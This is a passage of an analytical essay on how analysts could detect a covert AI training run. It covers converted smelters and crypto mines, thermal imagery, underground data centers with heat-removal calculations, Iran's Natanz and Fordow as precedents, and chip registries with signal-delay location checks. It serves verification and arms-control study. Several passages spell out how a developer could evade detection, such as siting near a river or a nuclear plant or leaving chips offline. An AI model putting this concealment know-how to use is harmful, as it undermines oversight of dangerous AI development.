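The grid connection reveals the least. The data center will use the five 161-kilovolt circuits that fed the smelter, and the electricity market will keep the site's pricing point, which is still named "BREC.Century". Someone reading the market's data would see the load disappear in 2022 and return several years later under the smelter's name.

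The equipment behind the substation has to change, because smelters run on direct current at very high amperage and servers don't. Data center transformers look much like other transformers, so an outsider would probably learn more from the delivery of new ones than from their appearance.

Demolition and construction would be harder to conceal. TeraWulf is clearing the site and expects 800 to 1,000 construction workers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why TeraWulf and Anthropic are driving the shift from crypto mining*, the first electricity is due in the second half of 2027 and full capacity in early 2028. Observers would have about two years to see a new building go up on an old industrial site. The article puts the campus at 401 MW of computing power, while the filing gives 370 MW, which leaves up to 112 MW for cooling and other overheads.

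A covert developer might keep the old buildings. The rooms where a smelter makes aluminum are often hundreds of meters long, and the racks for 33,000 H100s need only about 3,100 m². Dust, corrosive fumes and strong magnetic fields from a working smelter would be bad for servers, so the developer would probably have to shut down and seal off one hall. xAI converted a former appliance plant in Memphis into a training site, Colossus. It had to add gas turbines and a new substation, which a developer at a smelter wouldn't need.

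The cooling equipment would still have to go outdoors. A 50 MW cluster would need roughly 40 units of about 1 MW each, the size of those Epoch AI counted at another TeraWulf site. An analyst comparing images from before and after would see them appear on a roof or in a yard, but without the earlier image they could pass for part of the plant. TeraWulf plans no cooling towers, which Koopmanschap and Barten rely on to recognize sites above 10 MW. Smelters also don't need their neighbors' approval for a large power line or a noisy yard. Hawesville already has zoning for heavy industry, and a local official told WKU Public Radio (*Data center developer purchases former western Kentucky aluminum smelter*, 2026) that he saw no way for opponents to challenge the sale.

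Water use might not help an analyst either. Kentucky allowed the project to withdraw up to as much water as the smelter could, so the permit resembles the old one even though TeraWulf says its cooling system will take no water from the river. Only meter readings would show the drop in water use. A lack of backup generators would prove little, since a developer who can restart a run from saved weights may go without them.

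If the whole smelter closed, the changes in staff and freight would be the hardest to disguise. A smelter consumes about two tonnes of alumina, which is refined from ore, for every tonne of metal, so a 482 MW plant would receive roughly 600,000 tonnes of alumina a year. An analyst who saw the trains or barges stop while the plant's electricity use continued would have a strong lead. Laid-off employees could also talk. If the developer used only 3% of a large smelter, deliveries and the parking lot would look almost normal.

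Most of the remaining evidence is in records. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests checking building permits, grid requests, job advertisements, company ownership and imports of server equipment. Baker and colleagues also suggest using information from suppliers of specialized data center parts. These methods work best where records are public and suppliers cooperate. Many Chinese smelters have their own power stations, so a state could avoid involving even a utility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring off-grid generation for this reason. Smoke from such a power station shows that it is running, but not which of the smelter's buildings gets the electricity.

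### Rockdale in infrared

Thermal images might show what ordinary photographs do not, since a working smelter and a data center release heat in different places. Alcoa closed its smelter at Rockdale, Texas, in 2008, and bitcoin miners moved to the area about a decade later to use its power connections. In December 2025, the British satellite company SatVu published an infrared image of a mining campus there that it described as one of the largest data centers in the United States. SatVu did not name the operator.

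Each pixel in SatVu's thermal imagery covered 3.5 by 3.5 meters. The company reported distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and said the pattern showed which parts of the campus were working and which were dormant. An ordinary image shows the same equipment, but only sometimes whether it is running. An analyst could use thermal images to find out when a new hall starts up, or whether a supposedly closed factory is still using power.

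The image could not show what the machines were computing, because a chiller gives off heat in the same way whether it serves a bitcoin mine or an AI cluster. SatVu did not estimate the site's power in megawatts, and it does not appear to have published a comparison with meter readings that would let others judge the method's accuracy. The interpretation is also SatVu's own, and the company sells such images. A single image records one moment, so it cannot show whether the load is steady. 404 Media quotes a more general warning from Epoch AI that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, or how much.

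Thermal imaging from satellites may be more useful for checking a smelter than a crypto mine. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that SatVu also wants to monitor blast furnaces and cement kilns, and expects a future group of satellites to pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Cold production halls beside a busy electrical yard would be suspicious at a plant that was supposed to be making metal. An operator who converted one hall out of many could say it was closed for maintenance, but that explanation would become less believable after a few months.

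### Mines that became AI data centers

Crypto mines are easier to convert than factories in one respect, because they already hold racks of computers. They are also common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That averages 75 MW per site, which is enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

Several crypto mining companies have openly moved into AI computing. TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in New York was a 685 MW coal plant, then a bitcoin mine from 2022, and is now becoming an AI campus with a planned 750 MW. Core Scientific agreed in June 2024 to refit about 200 MW for the cloud company CoreWeave, and its commitments had grown to about 590 MW by February 2025. AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role* reports plans for a 1.8 GW data center at Paducah, Kentucky, where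 a uranium enrichment plant once used more than 3 GW.

Bitcoin miners can run in simple sheds with fans in the walls, and lose only a little income when the power fails. Expensive AI chips need better cooling and fast connections to each other. TeraWulf budgets $9.5 million to $10 million per megawatt of computing capacity for buildings and permanent infrastructure, excluding servers. At that price, the building for a 50 MW run would cost around $400 million. An analyst watching a mine for signs of conversion would look for new cooling equipment, heavier construction and perhaps generators.

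A mine's electricity use may also reveal that it has been converted to AI training. Many miners in Texas shut down when power prices spike, because they would otherwise lose money or because the grid operator pays them to stop. A training run on costly chips has a strong incentive to continue. A mine that stopped responding to prices may therefore have changed its business, although a long-term contract for cheap power would have the same effect. The grid operator and the utility hold the usage data.

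All the conversions above were public, so they don't show whether an analyst could have found them without being told. But they do make a covert conversion less conspicuous. When data centers outbid smelters for power, adding rows of fans to a closed plant looks like an ordinary business decision.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

China's 2021 crackdown on bitcoin mining was close to an experiment in hidden computing. The central government announced it in May, provinces ordered mines to close over the following weeks, and a national ban followed in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group, tracked what happened through the internet addresses of miners who connect to mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share the rewards.

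By Cambridge's estimates, China's share of the world's bitcoin computing was about 75% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. It fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to about 22% in September and was still 21% in January 2022. Nobody could have built that much capacity in a month, and the researchers concluded that many miners had probably never stopped, and had used foreign proxy services to disguise their location until they felt safer. The percentages are rough because the sample covers only the pools that shared data, which account for well under the world's total mining.

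The bitcoin network used between 10 and 16 GW at the time. A fifth of that is 2 to 3 GW, or 40 to 60 times the power needed for a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. Illegal mining also continued. In November 2025, Reuters reported an industry estimate that put China back in third place worldwide, with about 14% of bitcoin mining.

Miners told CNBC in late 2021 that they had split their machines among several sites so that none stood out on the grid. Some drew power directly from small hydroelectric dams that were not connected to the main grid. They also hid their internet addresses. An AI developer might use the same methods, which worked against a government that controlled the country's electricity and telecommunications.

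The authorities found other mines through network traffic and electricity records. In Jiangsu province, the communications regulator traced thousands of internet addresses connecting to mining pools and reported that about a fifth belonged to state bodies such as universities and government offices. Mines were harder to detect when officials helped disguise them. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, Jiangxi province, to life in prison for corruption and for supporting a mining company that had used about 10% of the city's electricity. According to the party's disciplinary body, he had told subordinates to falsify statistics and reclassify the company's power use. The operation ran for several years before the ban, and a corruption investigation exposed it.

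Bitcoin mining differs most from AI training in how easily outsiders can measure it. Bitcoin's total computing power is publicly visible because the network adjusts the difficulty of mining to match it. Observers could see that total fall by about half in the summer of 2021 and recover by the end of the year. Mines must also contact a pool continually, which is how both Cambridge and the Jiangsu regulator found them. A covert training run adds to no public total, and a single-site run needs hardly any outside connection once its data has arrived.

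Mining machines also work independently, so a thousand of them in a thousand basements earn as much as a thousand in one hall. A developer who scattered AI chips the same way would waste most of their computation.

Mining hardware also differs from AI hardware. When the ban began, China already had millions of mining machines, and Chinese companies made most of the world's supply. Each machine cost a few thousand dollars, had no other use and was not subject to export restrictions, so owners had a strong incentive to keep it running. An AI cluster drawing similar power would contain over a million chips, which cost many times more than mining machines and come from a handful of manufacturers.

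The government's role may be the most important difference between hidden crypto mining and a state's hidden training run. Beijing wanted to find the miners and could inspect any building in the country, yet a fifth of the world's mining continued there, perhaps because some local officials profited and because the offense was not Beijing's highest priority. Foreign analysts looking for a state's own training run would have none of those powers, and the government would be helping to hide it. However, the run would depend on thousands of specialized staff and a large purchase of chips, neither of which the miners needed.

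## Underground and hardened data centers

A state that doubts it could hide its chips in a factory could put them inside a mountain. Rock blocks cameras and protects the hall against bombs, but all of the heat still has to come out. Existing underground data centers manage to remove their heat, but their owners advertise them, so they don't show whether a state could keep such a site secret. The best evidence on that comes from Iran's two buried uranium plants, at Natanz and Fordow, though a plant like Fordow probably needs less than a hundredth of the power of a frontier run.

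### Getting the heat out

Water is the most compact way to carry heat out of a tunnel. The flow depends on how much the water warms on its way through:

water flow = heat ÷ (4,186 joules per kg per degree × temperature rise)

Removing 100 MW of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes 2,390 kg per second, or about 2.4 cubic meters. That flow would fill an Olympic swimming pool every 17 minutes for as long as the run lasts. Letting the water warm by 20°C would halve the flow but make the discharge stand out more in a thermal image.

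A cooling tower needs much less water because it removes heat by evaporation, but the vapor has to escape into the open air. The site could also blow air through the tunnels. The table compares the three methods, assuming that the air warms by 20 degrees.

| Load | Example | Water warmed by 10 K | Water evaporated | Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 MW | 10^25 FLOP in 740 days | 17 liters/s | 25 m³ a day | 29 m³/s |
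| 7 MW | 10^26 FLOP in 740 days | 0.17 m³/s | 250 m³ a day | 290 m³/s |
| 50 MW | 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 1.2 m³/s | 1,800 m³ a day | 2,100 m³/s |
| 100 MW | 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 2.4 m³/s | 3,500 m³ a day | 4,100 m³/s |
| 1,250 MW | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days | 30 m³/s | 44,000 m³ a day | 52,000 m³/s |

Air cooling is impractical for the larger sites. Removing 100 MW of heat with air moving at 10 meters per second, a strong breeze, would require an exhaust opening about 20 meters on each side and an equally large intake.

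These loads assume H100s running in 16-bit precision at 35% utilization, and weaker chips give off more heat for the same work. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes an above-ground data center in northern China with the computing power of about 32,000 H100s, nearly enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. It has 169 MW of IT power, more than three times the 50 MW in the table, probably because it uses Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with American export controls. A buried copy would need about 4 cubic meters of cooling water per second.

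Generating the electricity underground would make the heat problem worse. A reactor or gas turbine turns only about a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, so a 100 MW data center with its own buried power plant would have to get rid of roughly 300 MW of heat.

### Why the rock can't absorb it

A mountain has more than enough rock to store the heat. The heat a 100 MW site releases in 100 days would warm 13 million cubic meters of granite, a cube about 240 meters on a side, by 30 degrees. But heat travels through rock too slowly to reach most of that volume in those 100 days.

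For a tunnel wall kept at a steady temperature above that of the surrounding rock, the average uptake over a run is:

heat per square meter = 2 × k × ΔT ÷ √(π × α × t)

Here ΔT is the temperature difference, t is the length of the run in seconds, k is the conductivity of the rock (about 2.6 watts per meter per degree for granite) and α is its diffusivity, or how fast heat spreads through it (about 1.2 × 10^-6 square meters per second). With a difference of 30 degrees and a run of 100 days, each square meter of wall absorbs an average of 27 watts. A 100 MW site would need 3.7 million square meters of wall, or roughly 100 km of tunnel 10 meters wide and 6 meters high. The rock absorbs heat more slowly as the run goes on, because the rock nearest the tunnel warms up.

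Wet, fractured rock would do better because moving groundwater carries heat away, but the warmed water may emerge nearby as a spring. An underground lake would also help for a while, but it would have to hold about 20 million cubic meters to absorb 100 MW for 100 days while warming by only 10 degrees.

Rock could absorb the heat of a very small site. A cluster of 200 H100s drawing 0.3 MW for 740 days would need about a kilometer of the same tunnel. But satellite analysts would probably overlook such a cluster in an ordinary building, so its owner would gain little by digging.

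### What remains on the surface

Burying a data center hides the equipment that analysts rely on most. Epoch AI's page *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* tracks construction of a 221 MW data center in China by checking which buildings have received chillers. An analyst looking at a tunnel entrance has no such equipment to count and would have to estimate the site's power from its connections to the outside.

A warm discharge is easiest to hide in a lot of cold water. If a 100 MW site released 2.4 cubic meters of warm water per second into a river flowing at 100 cubic meters per second, the river would warm by about a quarter of a degree once the water mixed. A thermal image might still show a plume near the outlet, but it would look much like the outflow from a factory or sewage works. The heat would be easier to hide near a power station. A nuclear plant producing 1 GW of electricity already releases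 about 2 GW of heat, so a 50 MW data center in a nearby hill would add only 2.5%, and its grid connection would be short and unremarkable.

Elsewhere, the electricity supply is hard to explain. A remote tunnel with a 50 MW connection needs a power line and probably a substation. Crews can bury the cable, but they have to dig a trench, and the utility still has a record of the load unless the state controls the utility.

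Excavation leaves a pile of broken rock. The racks for 33,000 H100s need about 3,100 square meters. If pumps, transformers and corridors triple that area and the ceilings are 8 meters high, crews must remove about 75,000 cubic meters of rock, which expands by around half when broken. The broken rock would fill about 7,000 trucks, or form a heap 5 meters high covering more than two hectares. Racks of newer GB200 chips take up a fifth of the floor space, so the heap would be about a fifth the size. Reusing a mine or an old military tunnel avoids most of the digging.

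Roads, fences and guards are weaker evidence, because armies build underground for many reasons. These features can also make a site more conspicuous, since a guarded tunnel in an empty valley draws scrutiny that a warehouse doesn't.

The same connections limit what hardening achieves. An enemy could stop a run in a hall 80 meters down by destroying the water intake or the substation, and chips shut down within minutes of losing their cooling. Developers can restart a run from saved progress, so such an attack would delay it by an amount that depends on how quickly the owner could make repairs.

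### Underground data centers today

Companies have long run data centers below ground. TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers* lists Pionen in Stockholm, the Swiss Fort Knox operated by Mount10, a British bunker run by Cyberfort, and Iron Mountain's underground facilities in the United States. It attributes their appeal to physical security, stable temperatures and national control over data. Stable temperatures help an archive, which gives off little heat, much more than they help a hall full of AI chips.

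Pionen is a former civil-defense bunker under about 30 meters of granite. Its backup generators and cooling system are each rated at about 1.5 MW, enough to support around 1,000 H100s. Those chips could perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, three times the level at which MIRI would ban a training run. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need more than 30 sites of this size.

Other sites are much larger. Lefdal Mine, a data center in a former olivine mine on the Norwegian coast, uses cold water from a deep fjord for cooling. Its operator advertises room to grow to about 200 MW, only part of which has been built. Tencent has dug server halls into a mountain in Guizhou, China, and plans to install about 300,000 servers there, which would draw around 100 MW at 300 to 400 W each. At full size, either site could power a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP, but neither could supply the 1,250 MW needed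 for a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Nobody tried to hide these data centers, so they are evidence only that burial is practical. Much also depends on location, since a developer in a dry region could not copy Lefdal's use of fjord water for cooling.

### Natanz

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility near Natanz. The underground plant was for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, for bombs. Many accounts credit the exiles with finding it.

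Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, thinks American intelligence found Iran's Natanz site first. *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post on his blog Arms Control Wonk, relies mainly on articles that the journalist Mark Hibbs wrote in December 2002. Hibbs's sources told him that American analysts had grown more suspicious over about a year, based on high-resolution satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. In mid-2002 the United States gave the site's exact coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, whose staff examined commercial photographs of the site.

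Lewis (2007) points out in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* that the exiles made their announcement a few weeks after that and wrongly described the plant as a factory for reactor fuel. He suspects someone leaked them the information. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that it came from Israeli intelligence.

An informant may have given the Americans their first lead. Lewis cites a book by Ron Suskind, who wrote that American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner in the 1990s. Tinner belonged to the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge technology, and he stayed in it to identify its customers. Lewis's account is a reconstruction because much of the record remains classified, but it explains why analysts would have known what to look for when Iran began digging.

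Once outsiders had the location, they could work out the plant's purpose. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used the exiles' information to find and buy commercial satellite images. In December 2002 it judged from the buildings that Natanz was probably a centrifuge plant and did not appear to be operating. The US State Department accused Iran of intending to harden and bury the facility, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003).

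Iran had started building Natanz around 2000 or 2001, so the site stayed secret from the public for one to two years and from American analysts for less. The large holes were visible from above until Iran covered them. Commercial images still show excavation there. Stanford FSI's *A class project shines new light on an Iranian nuclear facility* describes how two Stanford students used them in 2021 to study a new underground area southwest of the main complex.

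### Fordow

Once inspectors had access to Natanz, Iran could not make bomb-grade uranium there without being noticed, so American, British and French intelligence expected a second, secret plant and looked for it. According to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), they had been watching a site near Qom for several years before they revealed it on 25 September 2009. The site, now known as Fordow, was designed to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for one or two bombs a year.

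Iran probably did not dig all of the tunnels at Qom for uranium enrichment. Brannan, in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, compared images from 2004, 2005 and 2009 and concluded that the site began as one of the military's many tunnel complexes. Iran's atomic energy organization seems to have taken it over after March 2005. Truthout's *Iran Uses Fear of Covert Nuclear Sites to Deter Attack* cites Brannan's estimate that construction of the enrichment facility began between mid-2006 and mid-2007, which would mean it stayed secret from the public for two to three years.

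Satellite images could not show what the tunnels were for. An American official said in the briefing that, early in construction, a facility like this "could have multiple uses". Confidence that it was an enrichment plant became high only in 2009, according to the government's prepared answers in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Qom Q As*. Iran was installing centrifuge infrastructure that year and would not be able to begin enrichment before 2010, according to the government's talking points in the institute's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*.

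At Fordow, satellites mainly tracked the progress of construction, while intelligence from inside the program was more specific. Intercepted communications revealed the plan for 3,000 centrifuges, and intelligence services obtained detailed plans for equipping and running the plant, according to the International Reporting Project's *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment*.

Iran notified the IAEA of Fordow, a new enrichment plant, four days before the public announcement. American officials said Iran had learned that the plant was no longer secret. Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009) objects that journalists had only unnamed officials' word for this, and that one official shifted from "we learned" to "we believe". Truthout argues that Iran wanted foreign intelligence to notice the site, and cites an anti-aircraft battery placed nearby. If so,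 Fordow is a poor test of whether a site can be hidden, because Iran was not trying very hard to hide it.

### How far the nuclear cases apply

Iran's plants are a biased sample because they were exposed, and plants that stay undiscovered cannot be studied. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, a nuclear site that satellites had photographed for decades. No government had publicly identified the hall beforehand.

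Searches of underground sites also produce false alarms. In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. They had to negotiate a visit to find out that the tunnels were empty. In a later case, Lewis and his colleagues used mostly online information to conclude that a suspected site in Iran probably did not contain centrifuges. The Iranian site was easier to check because much more information had become public.

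The biggest difference between a data center and a centrifuge plant is how much power they use. If each of Fordow's 3,000 planned machines drew 100 W, including its share of the building's equipment, the plant would use 0.3 MW. The 100 W is a rough allowance, but even at five times that level the plant would use only 1.5 MW. An ordinary ventilation system could remove Fordow's heat, and its electricity demand would be unremarkable on a military base. A 50 MW training run needs about 170 times as much power as the 0.3 MW estimate, so it would produce too much heat for ordinary ventilation, and its electricity demand would be unusual even for a military base.

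A covert centrifuge plant has two weaknesses that a data center lacks. It needs a supply of uranium in a particular chemical form, which is why Gerami and Acton (2009) warned in *What Else Is Iran Hiding?* that the Qom plant might be a sign of other hidden facilities. It also leaves traces of enriched uranium on surfaces, which inspectors can find long after the work has stopped. An AI site needs a large delivery of chips, and afterward little more than electricity and cooling. When the run ends, the owner can copy the weights to a few drives and put the chips to legal use.

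An underground AI training site also takes less time to prepare than an enrichment plant like Fordow. Analysts needed about two to three years from the start of construction at Fordow to become highly confident that it was an enrichment plant, but they did so before it could enrich any uranium. A developer with an empty tunnel and a power line might install the chips within a year and finish training 100 days later. If analysts took as long to identify that site, they would be too late to prevent the run.

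Burial delayed an attack on Iran's enrichment plants but did not prevent one. In June 2025, more than 15 years after the locations of Fordow and Natanz became public, American aircraft struck both sites with bombs designed to penetrate deep underground.

### Beijing Military City

Analysts have also speculated about a buried AI program at a huge construction site about 30 km southwest of Beijing, which the *Financial Times* reported on in early 2025 using Planet Labs satellite images. Intelligence analysts have reportedly nicknamed the site Beijing Military City. According to Global Construction Review's *China building ‘doomsday fortress’ 10 times bigger than Pentagon*, it covers 6 square kilometers, with deep excavations and more than 100 cranes. Reporters found signs banning photography and drones, and guards refused to discuss the project.

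Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the site could also hold a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Writing in a personal capacity, he argues that a command center would justify the guards and secrecy, that the site has room to expand, and that nearby Qinglong Lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He calls his review preliminary and non-specialist, and acknowledges that he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

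The claims about the site rest on very different evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Large excavations and more than 100 cranes | Satellite images |
| Several underground facilities joined by passages | An imagery analyst's interpretation, which he described as possible |
| A wartime command center | Judgments by current and former intelligence officials, based partly on size and partial burial |
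| A data center for AGI | Webster's hypothesis, with no direct evidence |

Even the military interpretation is uncertain. The analyst, Renny Babiarz, formerly of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said he needed more information to assess the construction fully. Taiwan News reports that observers had seen no military presence at the site. Hsu Yen-chi, a Taiwanese researcher, thinks it looks more like an administrative complex or a large training base than a nuclear bunker, according to Asia Times. Next Wave Wire's *Satellite Photos Renew Scrutiny of China's 'Military City'* (2026) reported that, as of May 2026, the Chinese government still had not explained the site's purpose.

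Webster's argument from size is weak. He compares the site's roughly 1,500 acres with 92 acres for Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. But 92 acres is about the 4 million square feet of floor space that Meta announced, and the campus's land covers about 2,250 acres. He also argues that training needs a single campus because distance slows communication, yet Nvidia lost very little speed when it split a test run between Chicago and Ashburn. Many other sites in China also have room for a data center.

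He also explains the lack of evidence by saying that a government would try to conceal a covert program. That is true, but it means the absence of signs cannot count against his hypothesis, and the same reasoning would fit any large secure site. An analyst needs evidence that would distinguish a data center from a command bunker.

Heat is the obvious sign to look for. A lake loses about 40 MW per square kilometer for each degree its surface warms. If a 100 MW data center released all its heat into a one-square-kilometer lake, the water would become 2 or 3 degrees warmer than nearby lakes. A gigawatt would be far too much for a lake that size. Lakes around Beijing normally freeze in winter, so a patch of open water in January would be visible even in free satellite images.

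A command bunker also needs much less electricity than a large training cluster, so new transmission lines and transformers able to deliver several hundred megawatts would be hard to explain by the military use alone. Their absence would be strong evidence against a site on the scale Webster has in mind, but would not rule out a cluster of a few megawatts, which could share the bunker's own power and cooling.

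## Counting chips or finding buildings

Analysts can find a building where chips are running by its cooling towers, power lines and heaps of excavated rock. Chip accounting instead follows each AI chip from the factory to its owner and location, and treats a missing chip as possible evidence of a hidden site. A perfect registry would expose a cluster of any size, even inside a mountain, but no such registry exists. By the best public estimate, smugglers alone had moved enough chips into China by the end of 2025 for about twenty 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Counting chips is still useful because a developer who keeps every site too small for satellites to notice needs many more chips.

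### From the factory to the owner

The basic calculation is a stocktake:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips confirmed at a declared location

Inspectors could start counting chips at the factories, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of fabrication plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. They would also have to examine the chips reported as faulty, because a working chip that the factory wrote off as scrap would never enter the registry.

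Each chip then needs an identity. A secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip is much harder to copy than a printed serial number, and the chip can use it to sign messages in a way no other chip could.

The registry records the first buyer and every later sale, export or disposal. If buyers and sellers both report, a mismatch points to chips that have left the legal trade. Customs records already allow a crude version of this check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

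Someone must also check that the chips are at the locations listed in the registry. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately if governments let them visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. Gathering the chips at fewer sites would make this cheaper, and export controls that keep chips in fewer countries reduce the number of governments that have to agree.

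Inspectors could also check a random sample of chips. If 33,000 chips were missing from a registry of 20 million, a sample of about 1,800 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But real registries contain clerical errors. If these put 1% of chips in the wrong place, inspectors would need a sample of more than 40,000 to tell the missing chips from the errors.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its signal

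Chips could also help to prove their own location. A server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip delay between a server and a chip adds at most 150 km to the possible distance between them, or about 100 km through ordinary fiber. Suppose the registry lists a chip in southern Malaysia, next to Singapore. If the chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is less than 750 km away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds even over a perfect connection. Servers in several countries could narrow down the chip's location while revealing only its general area.

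The method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one, because a congested network or an indirect route can also delay the reply. Scher and Thiergart see theft of the key as the main security problem, because whoever holds it can fake the chip's location. They think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method.

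A covert developer might leave the chips offline. The registry would then list them as unresponsive, along with broken chips and chips on classified networks, and inspectors would have to tell them apart. A chip that responds from the expected location may also be doing undeclared work, which only an audit of the site could reveal.

### Laws and hardware in late 2026

No country appears to keep a general registry of AI chips and their owners. Export licensing is the closest thing in American law. The rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert them. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*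 (2026). According to National Law Review, the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster explains. BIS had already declined to enforce it.

Most AI chips stay in the United States, where export rules don't cover them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up there since 2022, and about 10% in China. A government looking for a covert training run by an American company would therefore have to start with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies.

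The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, could add location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, and senators may include it in the annual defense bill. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a release from the House committee on China, lists mandatory location verification among the bill's provisions. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown.

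The bill's text supports the second account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism". Signals that reveal a chip's location would qualify, and so would periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose which to require, and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before an audit they expected. Negotiators were due to publish the final text of the defense bill in December 2026.

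The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates for location signals "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could make such signals work, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

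Even if Nvidia can do it, chips already in use may lack a sufficiently secure key, and inspectors would have to check those chips in person. Baker and colleagues warn that verifiers who rely on chips' security features may have to replace insecure chips.

### How accurate a registry must be

Epoch AI first counted about 15 million H100-equivalents. It has since estimated that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and were running about 16 million. The difference comes from an assumed three-month delay between sale and use. On that assumption, about 4 million H100-equivalents were in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation. This backlog is normal, but satellites could not find those chips.

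The total has probably doubled since then. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures that add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, chipmakers would have sold roughly 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about 42 million.

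If a registry lost track of 1% of the 20 million chips, the missing 200,000 could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilization, more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. One percent of 42 million chips could perform about twice as much.

Ruling out smaller runs requires a much more accurate chip count. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 0.17% of the 20 million chips, and one at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs 0.017%. A developer who spread 10^24 FLOP, the level of MIRI's proposed ban, over 740 days would need only about 45 chips, or one in 440,000.

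Public counts are far less accurate than that. Epoch AI corrected its figures for Nvidia chips held by Oracle in April 2026, lowering its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, according to its *Changelog*. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which reports revenue and some shipments, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium.

A registry that manufacturers had to update would avoid such errors for new chips. For chips already sold, officials would have to work out a starting count from sales records and inspections. Delay would make this harder by adding to the number of chips already sold. If Congress passed the bill in December and the Commerce Department took the full year, chipmakers would sell about 80 million more H100-equivalents in 2027 on the current trend, four times as many as they sold in all the years up to 2025.

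### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to give a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells, and gives 700,000.

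The result of the first method depends mainly on the share of smuggling that is detected. No evidence about chips settles what that share is. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

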